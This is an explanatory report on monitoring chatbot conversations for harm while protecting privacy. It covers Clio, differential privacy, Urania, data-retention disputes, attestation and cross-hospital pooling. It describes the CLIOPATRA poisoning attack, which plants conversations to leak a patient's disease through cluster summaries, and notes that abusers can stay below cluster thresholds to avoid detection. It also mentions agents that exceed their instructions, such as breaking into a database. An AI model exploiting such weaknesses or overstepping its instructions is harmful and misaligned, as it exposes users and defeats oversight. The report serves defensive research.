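Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains why this problem is worse for harms. If the model is asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will find some fault in every one unless "nothing notable" is an allowed answer. Anthropic's instructions also slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps staff notice problems, but ordinary legal guidance can end up under a title such as "uncredentialed legal advice".

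Anthropic warns against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and about 10% of conversations cover several topics but each goes into only one cluster. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to understand what each category contains. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to facets about the topic of a conversation. Nobody validated facets about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and a search for delusions would depend on facets of that kind.

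Before releasing the pilot's results, Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try to identify people from them. Given two weeks, the cluster descriptions and $1,000 of Claude credits, the specialists did not re-identify any users. But they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since it exposed no person or organisation, but plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially in future studies.

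Outsiders can still work out some hidden counts by subtraction, as they can with Sentinel's tables, but Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it reveals a fact about an identifiable person or group.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

The Imperial team worked from descriptions that already existed, but an attacker might also try to influence what Clio writes. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* on a local copy of Clio, so they put no real users at risk. They loaded it with 1,000 conversations from WildChat and added invented medical ones, in which users gave their age, sex, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew a target's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

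The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's. If they fall into the same cluster as the target's, the cluster can reach the minimum size even though it contains only one real patient. The planted text also interferes with the models that should remove personal details, and the target's disease then appears in the published description.

One version of the attack gave an answer only when its confidence was high. When Qwen models ran the copy, this version recovered the medical history of up to 65% of targets, and nearly 100% of its answers were right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, it answered for 17% of targets and was always right. Someone guessing from age, sex and symptom alone would have been right about 22% of the time, without being able to tell which guesses were right.

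The attack became less effective as the copy analysed more conversations. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, it produced an answer for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms for each. The main tests also left out Clio's final privacy check. Annamalai and colleagues tested such checks separately and found that they missed major leaks.

They reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring defences, including better filtering and tighter limits on access. In the August appendix, Anthropic explains why it doubts the threat. It reveals a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume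 of traffic and then pass automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit did not rule out their attack. Outside researchers now help to design the studies, so a dishonest researcher, or someone they know, could know the question in advance and have a motive to plant conversations. Anthropic had considered dishonest researchers and planted conversations separately, but not a researcher who plants conversations. In that case, Anthropic's protection rests mainly on the difficulty of inserting enough conversations, potentially millions, and Annamalai and colleagues cite claims that malicious actors already do this routinely.

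The reply is right that the audit could not have tested planting, because the clusters were finished when it began. But sampling protects users, because an attack can work only if the target's own conversation is in the sample. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in a thousand, an attack on a single conversation would fail at least 999 times in 1,000, however many accounts the attacker used to plant others. The danger to any one Claude user in the pilot was therefore probably very small. It would grow if Anthropic sampled more of its traffic, as a search for rare harms would require.

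### Differential privacy

Annamalai and colleagues conclude that filters and automated checks will not be enough without a formal guarantee. One of them, Peter Kairouz, works at Google and helped to build a system that offers such a guarantee. He therefore has an interest in the comparison, but the argument does not depend on it, because nobody can prove what a language model will leave out of a summary.

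Differential privacy is a guarantee that people can prove. It limits how much any one conversation can change the published result. An analysis M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

for every two sets of conversations D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and for every set of possible results E. The analysis has to include some randomness, because otherwise removing a conversation could change the result with certainty. Epsilon (ε) sets the limit. If it is 0, the results are equally likely with or without the woman's question about antidepressants, so they reveal nothing about her, but they reveal nothing about anyone else either. Delta (δ) allows for a very small chance of exceeding the limit.

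Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular conversation is in the data, and then sees the published results. With δ at 0, the employer's estimate can rise at most this far:

| Epsilon | Greatest change in the odds | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 1.04% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 17 | 24 million times | over 99.99% |

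These are worst cases. A system with a high epsilon may leak very little in practice, but hardly any of that protection then comes from the guarantee.

The usual way to protect a count is to add a random whole number k, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|), so that large changes are rare. Removing one conversation shifts the true count by 1, which changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. With an epsilon of 1, the published count is within 2 of the true count about 93% of the time, while with an epsilon of 0.1, errors of 14 are typical.

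If a company runs several analyses on the same conversations, it has to add their epsilons together, so repeated weekly counts gradually weaken the protection. Once a result is private, any further processing of it is private too, so a company can give noisy counts to an ordinary language model and publish the output.

### Google's Urania

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses these properties to rebuild Clio's process with a guarantee. Like Clio, it turns conversations into embeddings, but it finds the cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds noise. It then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to each cluster's size, and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.

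The biggest difference is in how Urania describes each cluster. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, choosing from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword comes up in the cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model then writes the description from those keywords alone. If someone planted a conversation designed to expose a patient's disease, the first model could still pick only words from the list, and one conversation could barely change their counts.

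Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chatbot conversations at several levels of privacy. They treated the output of a simplified, non-private Clio as the correct answer and measured what share of its topics Urania also found:

| Setting | Epsilon for the whole process | Clusters | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest privacy | 17 | about 3,700 | 72% |
| Strongest privacy | 5 | about 300 | 8% |

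Each total epsilon is the sum of the amounts for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list. Even the strongest privacy setting tested gives a fairly weak guarantee, judging by the employer example, and it lost nearly all the topics.

The losses also began early, with a small step up from the weakest setting removing only 11% of the clusters but cutting the share of topics found from 72% to 46%. The team suspects that private clustering systematically drops some kinds of conversation but could not tell which, and anyone looking for harms would want to know that first.

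Language models that compared descriptions from the two systems preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that Urania's descriptions were better, because the models gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5 and may simply favour broad descriptions. In one conversation, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The non-private system filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania, which may not have had a matching keyword on its list, filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

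Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to make or edit pictures. The researchers sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters without looking at any pictures or reading any requests, and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The clusters include logos for small businesses, chemistry diagrams and one called "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores".

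Their total epsilon was at most 0.04, which is a strong guarantee. Random sampling helps to make such low values possible, because any given conversation is probably not in the sample at all. If a company samples a share s of its conversations and analyses them with a given ε, the overall value is

ln(1 + s(e^ε − 1))

For instance, sampling 1% of conversations and using an epsilon of 1.6 gives an overall epsilon of just under 0.04. This guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so somebody with ten conversations about the same illness may have only a tenth of the protection, with an effective epsilon of up to 0.4.

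The study had some of the same limitations as Anthropic's pilot. Nobody could check the model's classifications against the conversations, and Urania could not link conversations from the same user. The study also analysed people's requests but not the model's responses. A similar study could estimate how many people ask for fake nude pictures of a classmate, but not how often the model makes one.

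### Harms too rare to show up

Both companies protect individuals by hiding what only a few people do, which can also hide serious harms that affect only a few people. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

A minimum cluster size can hide rare harms. If a harm occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, a study the size of those in Anthropic's pilot would contain about 12 cases. A minimum of 50 conversations per cluster, as in Google's study, would remove a cluster that small. Even without a minimum, k-means might not put so few cases in their own cluster, and the 12 conversations would then sit inside a larger one whose title described something else.

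More common harms can also be dropped if they are spread across clusters. Anthropic's earlier study found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, which would be about 192 in a sample of 250,000, well above the threshold of 50. But if k-means split them evenly among four clusters, according to whether the user was talking about religion, romance, physics or the police, each cluster would have 48 and none would pass. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small, which keeps their conversations in the results but gives them a vaguer description.

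Differential privacy creates a minimum size of its own whenever a system takes keywords from the conversations. The system can't publish a word that only one person used, so it adds noise to the number of conversations containing each word and publishes the word only if the result is above a threshold. For the method that Liu and colleagues describe, the threshold is

τ = (1/ε′) · ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1)δ′)], rounded up

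where ε′ and δ′ are epsilon and delta divided by the number of keywords allowed per conversation. With five keywords, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, the threshold is 66. A word that appears in 66 conversations has slightly less than an even chance of being published, and one that appears in ten has almost none.

A larger sample helps because these minimums are fixed numbers, not shares of the data. The harm in the example would reach 66 conversations in a sample of about 1.3 million, and analysing the whole sample would cost only about $650 at Clio's 2024 prices. The main drawback is weaker privacy, because users lose some of the protection that comes from probably not being in the sample. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimum cluster sizes would have the opposite effect, making outside studies safer for users but less able to detect rare harms.

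People who misuse a model can also avoid detection by keeping their activity below the minimum cluster size. Tamkin and colleagues would not say how many clusters Clio uses, because a group planning coordinated abuse could use that number to work out how small to stay to avoid being noticed.

Counting a harm that somebody has already defined is much easier. If a detector finds 50 conversations with signs of a delusion, adding noise with an epsilon of 1 will usually give a figure between 48 and 52. The detector's mistakes would be far larger than that. A provider could therefore publish a yearly total for each known harm with a strong privacy guarantee and little loss of accuracy. The noise matters more if the provider divides the total by week, country, age group and model version, because each small count gets as much noise as the total would.

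### Harms nobody has named

A fixed list makes new kinds of harm hard to find, even when they are common. Urania's list of 200 keywords could miss a new kind of harm, just as a shared table of flags would have missed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

Google's image study shows how easily this can happen. Tucker-Ray and colleagues removed conversations that didn't fit any of their five broad categories. Among recreational uses, they kept only clusters that matched trends already reported in the press or on social media. That was reasonable for a study of popular uses, but the discarded conversations could have included a new form of abuse.

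Newer systems take their categories from the data. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) replace private clustering, which they say deteriorates quickly as epsilon falls. Instead, a model suggests topics from keywords common enough to pass a noisy threshold, then assigns conversations to them. When epsilon is low, the topics become broader but still make sense. If no keyword passes, the model suggests topics from its general knowledge, so the list may look plausible but contain nothing learned from users.

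*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, because categories taken from the data miss rare subjects and fixed categories may rest on wrong assumptions. The system keeps the categories that pass the threshold and uses a model to suggest what might be missing. This could pick up a rare harm that a model can predict, such as advice to stop taking insulin, but not one that nobody has thought of.

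Clio has no fixed list of topics, but what it finds depends on the question it is set to answer about each conversation. If the question was what the user wanted, Clio would have spread the users whom the chatbot flattered in April 2025 across business, poetry and medicine, because what they shared was how the chatbot replied. Asking whether the chatbot pushed back would have grouped them together, but somebody would have had to think of that question. User complaints can suggest such questions, as complaints on Twitter did that month.

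A provider can reduce the conflict by searching and counting separately. A few authorised staff would search without a minimum cluster size, as Anthropic's safety team did, and read conversations when something looked wrong. Once they had defined a new harm, a detector could count it across all users' conversations, and the provider could publish the totals with noise added. During the search, users' privacy would depend on the company's access controls. Outsiders would not learn of a harm that had affected only a dozen people unless the company disclosed it, because the published clusters would leave out groups that small.

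## Leaving the logs with the customer and sending back only alerts

Anthropic can search its users' conversations for harm only because it stores them. But AI companies have promised many business customers zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms ask for this because they have their own duties of confidentiality.

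The promise has always had exceptions. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results from its safety classifiers, the programs that check requests for misuse, and may store content to comply with the law or combat harm. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that checking each request and then discarding it was no longer enough for their strongest models. After a dispute with customers, both arrived at something close to a distributed data network, in which the customer keeps the logs, the provider's software examines them and the provider receives only alerts.

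### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Some attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. Software that judges each request separately could block nearly all of them without detecting that they are related.

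Only a small group of approved reviewers could open conversations, usually after software had flagged them. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the rest of the conversations after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Business customers objected. Many had bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies and had always kept prompts inside Amazon's systems. To use Fable 5, they had to let their data go to Anthropic. Chris Farris, a security researcher quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), argued that this removed the point of using Bedrock, and worried that American authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic. One customer with health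 records had a HIPAA contract with Amazon but did not know whether it could get one with Anthropic.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models because of a US export order. They later returned, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now says that stored Fable 5 logs stay with Amazon, whose own staff may review flagged logs.

Anthropic still defended the rule in August, in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. The company predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that its business might suffer, but called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

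### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed an alternative on 19 August, though it agreed with Anthropic about the problem. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another. A student could ask either question, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

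OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how the system would handle such a case. Suppose both questions come from an account at a hospital. The hospital keeps the prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's software examines related interactions together and, if it finds a worrying pattern, sends the hospital a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the conversations even then. The hospital's security team has to find out what happened, and can send OpenAI some of the material if it wants to appeal or explain.

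OpenAI was also developing an option to store the logs itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Under either option, OpenAI still keeps flagged images that may show child sexual abuse for its staff to check, because American law requires providers to report them.

An alert of this kind contains very little information. If OpenAI used 20 categories and four levels of severity, each alert could take only 80 values, too few to convey the text of a prompt. But how well it protects privacy depends on the categories. OpenAI would learn almost nothing about a law firm's clients from an alert labelled "attempted password theft", but one labelled "discusses an unannounced merger" would give away a secret. A customer therefore needs to know the categories as well as where the logs are.

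The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that Abridge, whose software writes doctors' notes, helped shape the design. OpenAI began rolling out the system on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. OpenAI has also published a technical white paper, which Miller (2026) cites in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, along with one from Anthropic on a related design.

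### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own solution on 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview. It kept the 30-day retention period but let customers hold the logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a bank can store its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and record of who has looked at what.

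Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this traffic, so it can compare today's requests with those of previous weeks. It looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen employee logins. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that it can detect AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by breaking into an internal database.

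When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which the bank's security team collects from its own storage. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look those up in the bank's logs. Customers had asked to do this work themselves. Many operate under rules about who may see legal papers or reports of drug side effects, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance.

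Anthropic says its employees don't need to review anything. It doesn't say in its announcement whether its systems also receive a copy of each alert, which matters if a customer ignores one. Pogorelec reports that for Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leave that company's environment.

Customers have to opt in separately to using their own storage, using their own keys and having fully automated review, so a customer that moved its logs but did not choose automated review could presumably still have outside reviewers. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfers.

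The first customers received the system on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). It is now in public beta, and support for Microsoft's cloud is planned. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications. Anthropic's real-time filters still apply to these customers, and Anthropic can still act against misuse. This temporary arrangement ends on Bedrock on 31 December 2026.

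The customers who won this change had a lot of bargaining power. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a banking security group helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what the software could examine and when a person could look. Any monitoring scheme has to settle these questions, but consumers had no comparable group to negotiate for them.

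### Checking what the monitoring software does

Even when the customer holds the encryption keys, the monitoring software can still read conversations, because it has to decrypt them to examine them. The keys protect the stored files from a thief or a curious employee, but they don't limit what the software looks for or sends back. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and says verifying it is the hard part.

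Confidential computing can help. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory that even the computer's operator can't read. A procedure called remote attestation then lets someone elsewhere check which program is running there:

1. The customer's computer sends the isolated machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code.
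3. It signs the fingerprint, the random number and the program's public encryption key, using a secret key that the manufacturer has vouched for.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one published for the program it expects.
5. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the isolated program can read it, and sends it.

The random number prevents a dishonest operator from reusing an old certificate. The signed message must also include the encryption key, because otherwise the operator could substitute a different key and read the prompt.

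OpenAI is now testing this approach for running the model itself. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that a small group of business customers began using Private Inference on 25 November, and that OpenAI has not given a date for general release. Zero data retention governs only what happens to a prompt after processing, while Private Inference is also meant to stop OpenAI's engineers from seeing the prompt during processing. Its companion system, Private Safety Processing, still uses software to check the content for misuse.

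*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run systems of this type, but warns that users still have to trust the chip maker and the abuse-monitoring software. Attestation itself probably adds little overhead. In the prototype described in *OpenPcc* (2026), attestation added less than 10% to the time a graphics processor needed to handle a request with a small model. That figure excludes the cost of the isolated hardware.

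Some smaller companies have sold private inference for longer, and their security failures are a warning. Miller describes a breach at Phala, where a server was running in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited a flaw in the program inside the isolated area. The fingerprint could not have prevented this, because it shows which program is running, not whether it is secure. Volunteer reviewers had noticed only part of the NEAR AI weakness in August. Four volunteer reviews of a third company's encryption, including one by Miller, also missed a serious flaw.

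Attestation could also let outsiders check the scope of monitoring. The fingerprint would have to cover the detector, its instructions, the list of categories and the code that sends the alerts. If a provider secretly added a category for employees who discuss joining a trade union, the fingerprint would change. Publishing the whole detector would help attackers avoid it, but an independent auditor could inspect it privately and publish the fingerprint with a plain description of what the detector looks for.

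Software updates make this difficult. A provider that discovers a new attack may want to change its detector within hours, before an auditor could check the change. It could update the detector at once, publicly record the new detector's fingerprint and let the auditor inspect it within a few days. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access, but lists updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

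Auditors also need to test how well the detector works, since a fingerprint can't show how many attacks the detector misses. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company.

### How the arrangement differs from Sentinel

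The two companies' systems resemble Sentinel in where the records sit, but less in who controls the process.

| | Sentinel | OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Insurers and health systems | Usually the business customer |
| Who writes the query | The FDA and its coordinating centre | The company that sells the model |
| How the holder keeps control | It reviews the program and the output | It controls the keys and access to the logs |
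| What comes out | Counts that include unharmed patients | Alerts about suspicious activity |
| Who investigates | The FDA | The customer |
| Which public body sees the results | The FDA | None |

The company that writes the query also decides which harms to look for. OpenAI and Anthropic look mainly for dangerous behaviour by users, such as planning a cyberattack. Both also look for agents that exceed their instructions, which is a fault in the product. But neither has announced that it will search these logs for wrong doses in discharge summaries or replies that encourage delusions. Sentinel, by contrast, checks whether the product itself injures people, and drug companies do not choose which harms it looks for.

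It makes sense to let customers judge their own alerts, because they often have the context to do so. A security firm that tests its clients' defences will set off many alerts about hacking, and its staff can quickly tell which ones are innocent. But a customer may want to ignore or hide a true alert, for example to avoid bad publicity. And if the customer is the attacker, it learns from the alert that its activity has been noticed. OpenAI's design handles these cases better in principle, because OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity and can act without the customer's cooperation.

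Gogia points out that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. It may also move the knowledge gained from investigating. When a hospital decides an alert was false, the provider doesn't find out unless the hospital reports back. The provider would hear about some mistakes through appeals, but customers have little reason to contact it about correct alerts, so appeals would make the detector look worse than it is. If customers also sent back a label for each alert, "true", "false" or "unclear", the provider could measure how often its alerts were right without seeing any conversations.

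No public body receives even the total number of alerts. OpenAI already receives the category and severity of each alert, so it could publish weekly counts across all its customers, along with the number of requests it monitored.

Axios reports that OpenAI's system does not cover people on ChatGPT's free or paid personal plans, whose conversations OpenAI stores under its existing rules. Extending the system to them would be hard, because it depends on the customer having somebody to investigate alerts, such as a bank's security team. A man who believes that strangers are sending him coded messages can't be expected to assess an alert about his own delusion. An isolated program could still count such conversations and return only totals, but it could not get him any help.

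Keeping the logs with the customer has an unexpected advantage for hospitals, because the record of AI use and the patient's health record are then in the same organisation. Without sending anything to the provider, a hospital could check whether patients whose discharge summaries came from one model version came back on the wrong medication more often than others. Hospitals could already record their prompts, but Enterprise Frontier Safeguards requires customers to keep them for at least a month, and many readmissions happen within that time. To detect slower harms, the hospital would have to store the logs for longer, or at least note in the health record which model version it had used.

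### Patterns spread over several customers

Anthropic justified retention by the need to compare activity "across time and accounts", and OpenAI also wants to catch attackers who coordinate several accounts. A single customer may have thousands of accounts, so both systems can presumably find patterns across that customer's accounts. In their announcements, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains whether the software can connect the logs of two different customers.

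Suppose an attacker steals logins from six companies and sends five requests through each. If each company's detector needs ten related requests to raise an alert, none of them will raise one. A provider that held all the logs could see thirty related requests.

Alerts don't fully solve the problem even when the detector raises them. Suppose OpenAI normally receives 200 alerts a week about password theft from all its customers. If they occur independently, the number will typically vary by about 14 from week to week, so six more from one attacker would not stand out, though fifty more probably would. Even then, OpenAI would know only that password theft had increased, because the category doesn't show whether the alerts involve the same target or the same stolen passwords.

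Customers can share such details voluntarily, and banks already have organisations they could use for this. A provider could also have each customer's software return coded versions of certain details, such as the address of a server used in an attack, and look for matches. Simple codes are weak protection, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can encode them all and see which match. The provider would also be linking activity across organisations, which is one of the forms of centralisation that customers wanted to avoid.

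Anthropic's original rule therefore had an advantage against this type of attack. The size of that advantage is unclear because neither company has published how many attacks it found only by comparing different customers' logs. Without that figure, a hospital can't judge how much safety it gives up by keeping its logs to itself.

Many of the harms that a learning healthcare system looks for are easier to find across several organisations than within one. If a new model version occasionally writes the wrong dose in a summary, fifty hospitals might each see one or two extra mistakes and put them down to chance. Together, they could notice the problem by adding up their mistakes and summaries for each version, without matching patients or comparing conversations.

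## Combining results from several organisations

Suppose each of the fifty hospitals uses the model to write 10,000 discharge summaries a month. With the old version, a hospital typically finds two summaries a month with a wrong dose, and with the new version it finds four. One hospital can't conclude much from that, because when the average is two, chance alone produces four or more about one month in seven. Together, the hospitals find about 200 mistakes a month instead of 100, and chance almost never produces a rise that large.

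Small organisations also need each other's data when a harm is rare. If a chatbot does serious harm once in 10 million conversations, a company with 2 million conversations a month will have one case every five months on average. OpenAI, with more than a billion weekly users, would have plenty of cases in its own logs if it could recognise them. The largest providers therefore have the least to gain from pooling.

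Harm is harder to count when people move between services. Someone planning a break-in could split their questions between two companies' chatbots. Each company would see only an innocent question and count no attack, so adding up their counts would miss it. To detect it, the companies would have to recognise that both questions came from the same person.

### Counts, cases and model updates

Counts show how often a known problem occurs and reveal little about any individual, but they don't explain why a model wrote the wrong dose. Finding the cause usually means sharing individual cases, including the draft, the correct dose and how the doctor handled the draft. One well-described case may be enough. But a case contains much more private information than a count, and it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

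Organisations can also use federated learning to train a detector together without exchanging records. A coordinator sends every hospital a copy of the detector, which is a large set of numbers. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and returns only the changes to those numbers. The coordinator averages the changes, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, then sends out the updated detector for another round. If a hospital with 1,000 records would raise one number by 0.4 and a hospital with 3,000 would raise it by 0.1, the coordinator raises it by 0.175.

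Two London hospital trusts, Moorfields and UCLH, use a federated platform to train models for eye disease and diabetes, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI use cases spotlighted by the WEF for work with FLock.io* (2026). Several AI companies could use the same method to train a better detector of delusions than any of them could alone. Each company would still have to run the detector on its own logs, and the companies would have to add up their results. The model changes that each organisation returns can reveal something about its records, so federated learning often needs the cryptographic protection described next.

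### Adding up numbers without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn a total without learning what each organisation contributed. Suppose three AI companies, A, B and C, have each counted their conversations in one week that show signs of a severe delusion. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one company adds to its count and the other subtracts. Here A and B share the mask 700, A and C share −250, and B and C share 90.

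| Company | True count | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 120 + 700 + (−250) | 570 |
| B | 45 | 45 − 700 + 90 | −565 |
| C | 310 | 310 − (−250) − 90 | 470 |
| Total | 475 | | 475 |

The coordinator receives only the last column. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the total is correct.

A real system would choose masks from a much larger range and use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. On a clock with a million positions, −565 becomes 999,435. Every position is equally likely whatever the company's true count, so the coordinator can learn nothing about that count from the company's number alone. The three numbers now add up to 1,000,475, which wraps round to 475.

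If a company's connection fails, its partners' masks no longer cancel. Without B, the coordinator would add 570 and 470 and get 1,040 instead of 430, the true total for A and C. Practical versions handle this by having each company split a backup of its secrets among the others in advance.

The method can't protect a company if all the others work together. A and B can subtract their own 120 and 45 from the total and find that C had 310, without undoing any masks. In a network of 50 hospitals, 49 would have to work together to find the last one's count. Differential privacy wouldn't protect C much either, because noise chosen to hide a single conversation would usually leave A and B within about 2 of C's true count.

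A false number also goes unnoticed. If C enters 31 instead of 310, it sends 191 and the total comes out as 196, which gives the coordinator no reason to suspect anything. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, describes this as a conflict between keeping an input private and verifying it. Cryptographic signatures can prove which company sent a number, but not that the number is true. Remote attestation could show that the agreed detector produced the count, but a company could still give the detector only some of its logs, so an auditor would also have to check that the logs were complete. This is less of a problem for Sentinel's coordinating centre because it sees each insurer's results separately.

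Secure aggregation also can't show whether some of the 475 conversations came from the same person using two services. *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing*, by the US government team xD, demonstrates a protocol that could help, called Private Join and Compute. Each party scrambles its list of identifiers, such as email addresses, with a secret key. The parties then swap lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key. The order of the keys makes no difference, so an address on both lists ends up as the same code. One party also shuffles the codes before returning them, so the other can count the matches but can't tell which addresses matched. The protocol can also add up encrypted figures attached to the matching entries.

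A chatbot provider and a group of hospitals could use this to find out how many heavy users had been admitted to a psychiatric ward, without showing each other their lists. They would still need a legal right to do the matching. The total wouldn't help stop the person planning a break-in, because the companies would need to know which accounts were involved.

### What hospitals share so far

Hospitals have made more progress than AI companies. In November 2024, the American College of Radiology launched the Assess-AI registry, which now covers 12 uses of imaging AI, including finding bleeds in the brain and fractures in the neck. A participating hospital sends in the AI's result, the text of the radiologist's report, details of the scan and some information about the patient. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the hospital must first remove identifying details other than the date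 of the scan, and can preview the data before sending them.

A language model then reads each report and answers a set question, such as whether the radiologist found a bleed. The registry compares this answer with the AI's result. According to the *Assess AI Report User Guide*, the registry updates the hospital's figures for how often the two agree each month, and staff can compare them with national figures and those of similar hospitals. If the AI and the report disagree, staff can investigate the case in the hospital's own records.

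Assess-AI centralises more than Sentinel normally does, because the text of individual reports leaves the hospital. Its measure of performance also fails to catch errors that the software and the radiologist share. If both miss a broken neck, the registry counts that as agreement. The American College of Radiology described the registry's design at length in 2026, but its announcement gives neither the number of hospitals taking part nor any results.

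The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), from the British company Newton's Tree, leaves patient data in the hospital. It tracks the quality of the images going into an AI product, the product's results and how staff use those results. A hospital can view all its AI products together, and a supplier can view one product across several hospitals. Leeds Teaching Hospitals tested the service with products from two suppliers, and the dashboard showed new measurements within 20 seconds of each AI result.

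Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* reports that the pilot found clinicians at one site were too ready to accept the AI's output. The pilot also found image quality problems that the clinical team could correct. The account, written by Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, gives no figures for either finding. It is evidence that the software can run in a hospital, but not yet that pooling results across hospitals catches harm.

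The two projects interpret agreement differently. In Assess-AI, a high rate of agreement looks like good performance. *Newton’s Tree’s Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, a description on the British government's website, treats rising agreement as a possible sign that clinicians have stopped checking. Either interpretation could be right, and the rate alone can't show which. At Leeds, radiologists regularly reviewed cases and compared their own readings with the AI's. Those comparisons could show which interpretation is right if the radiologists read the cases before seeing the AI's answer.

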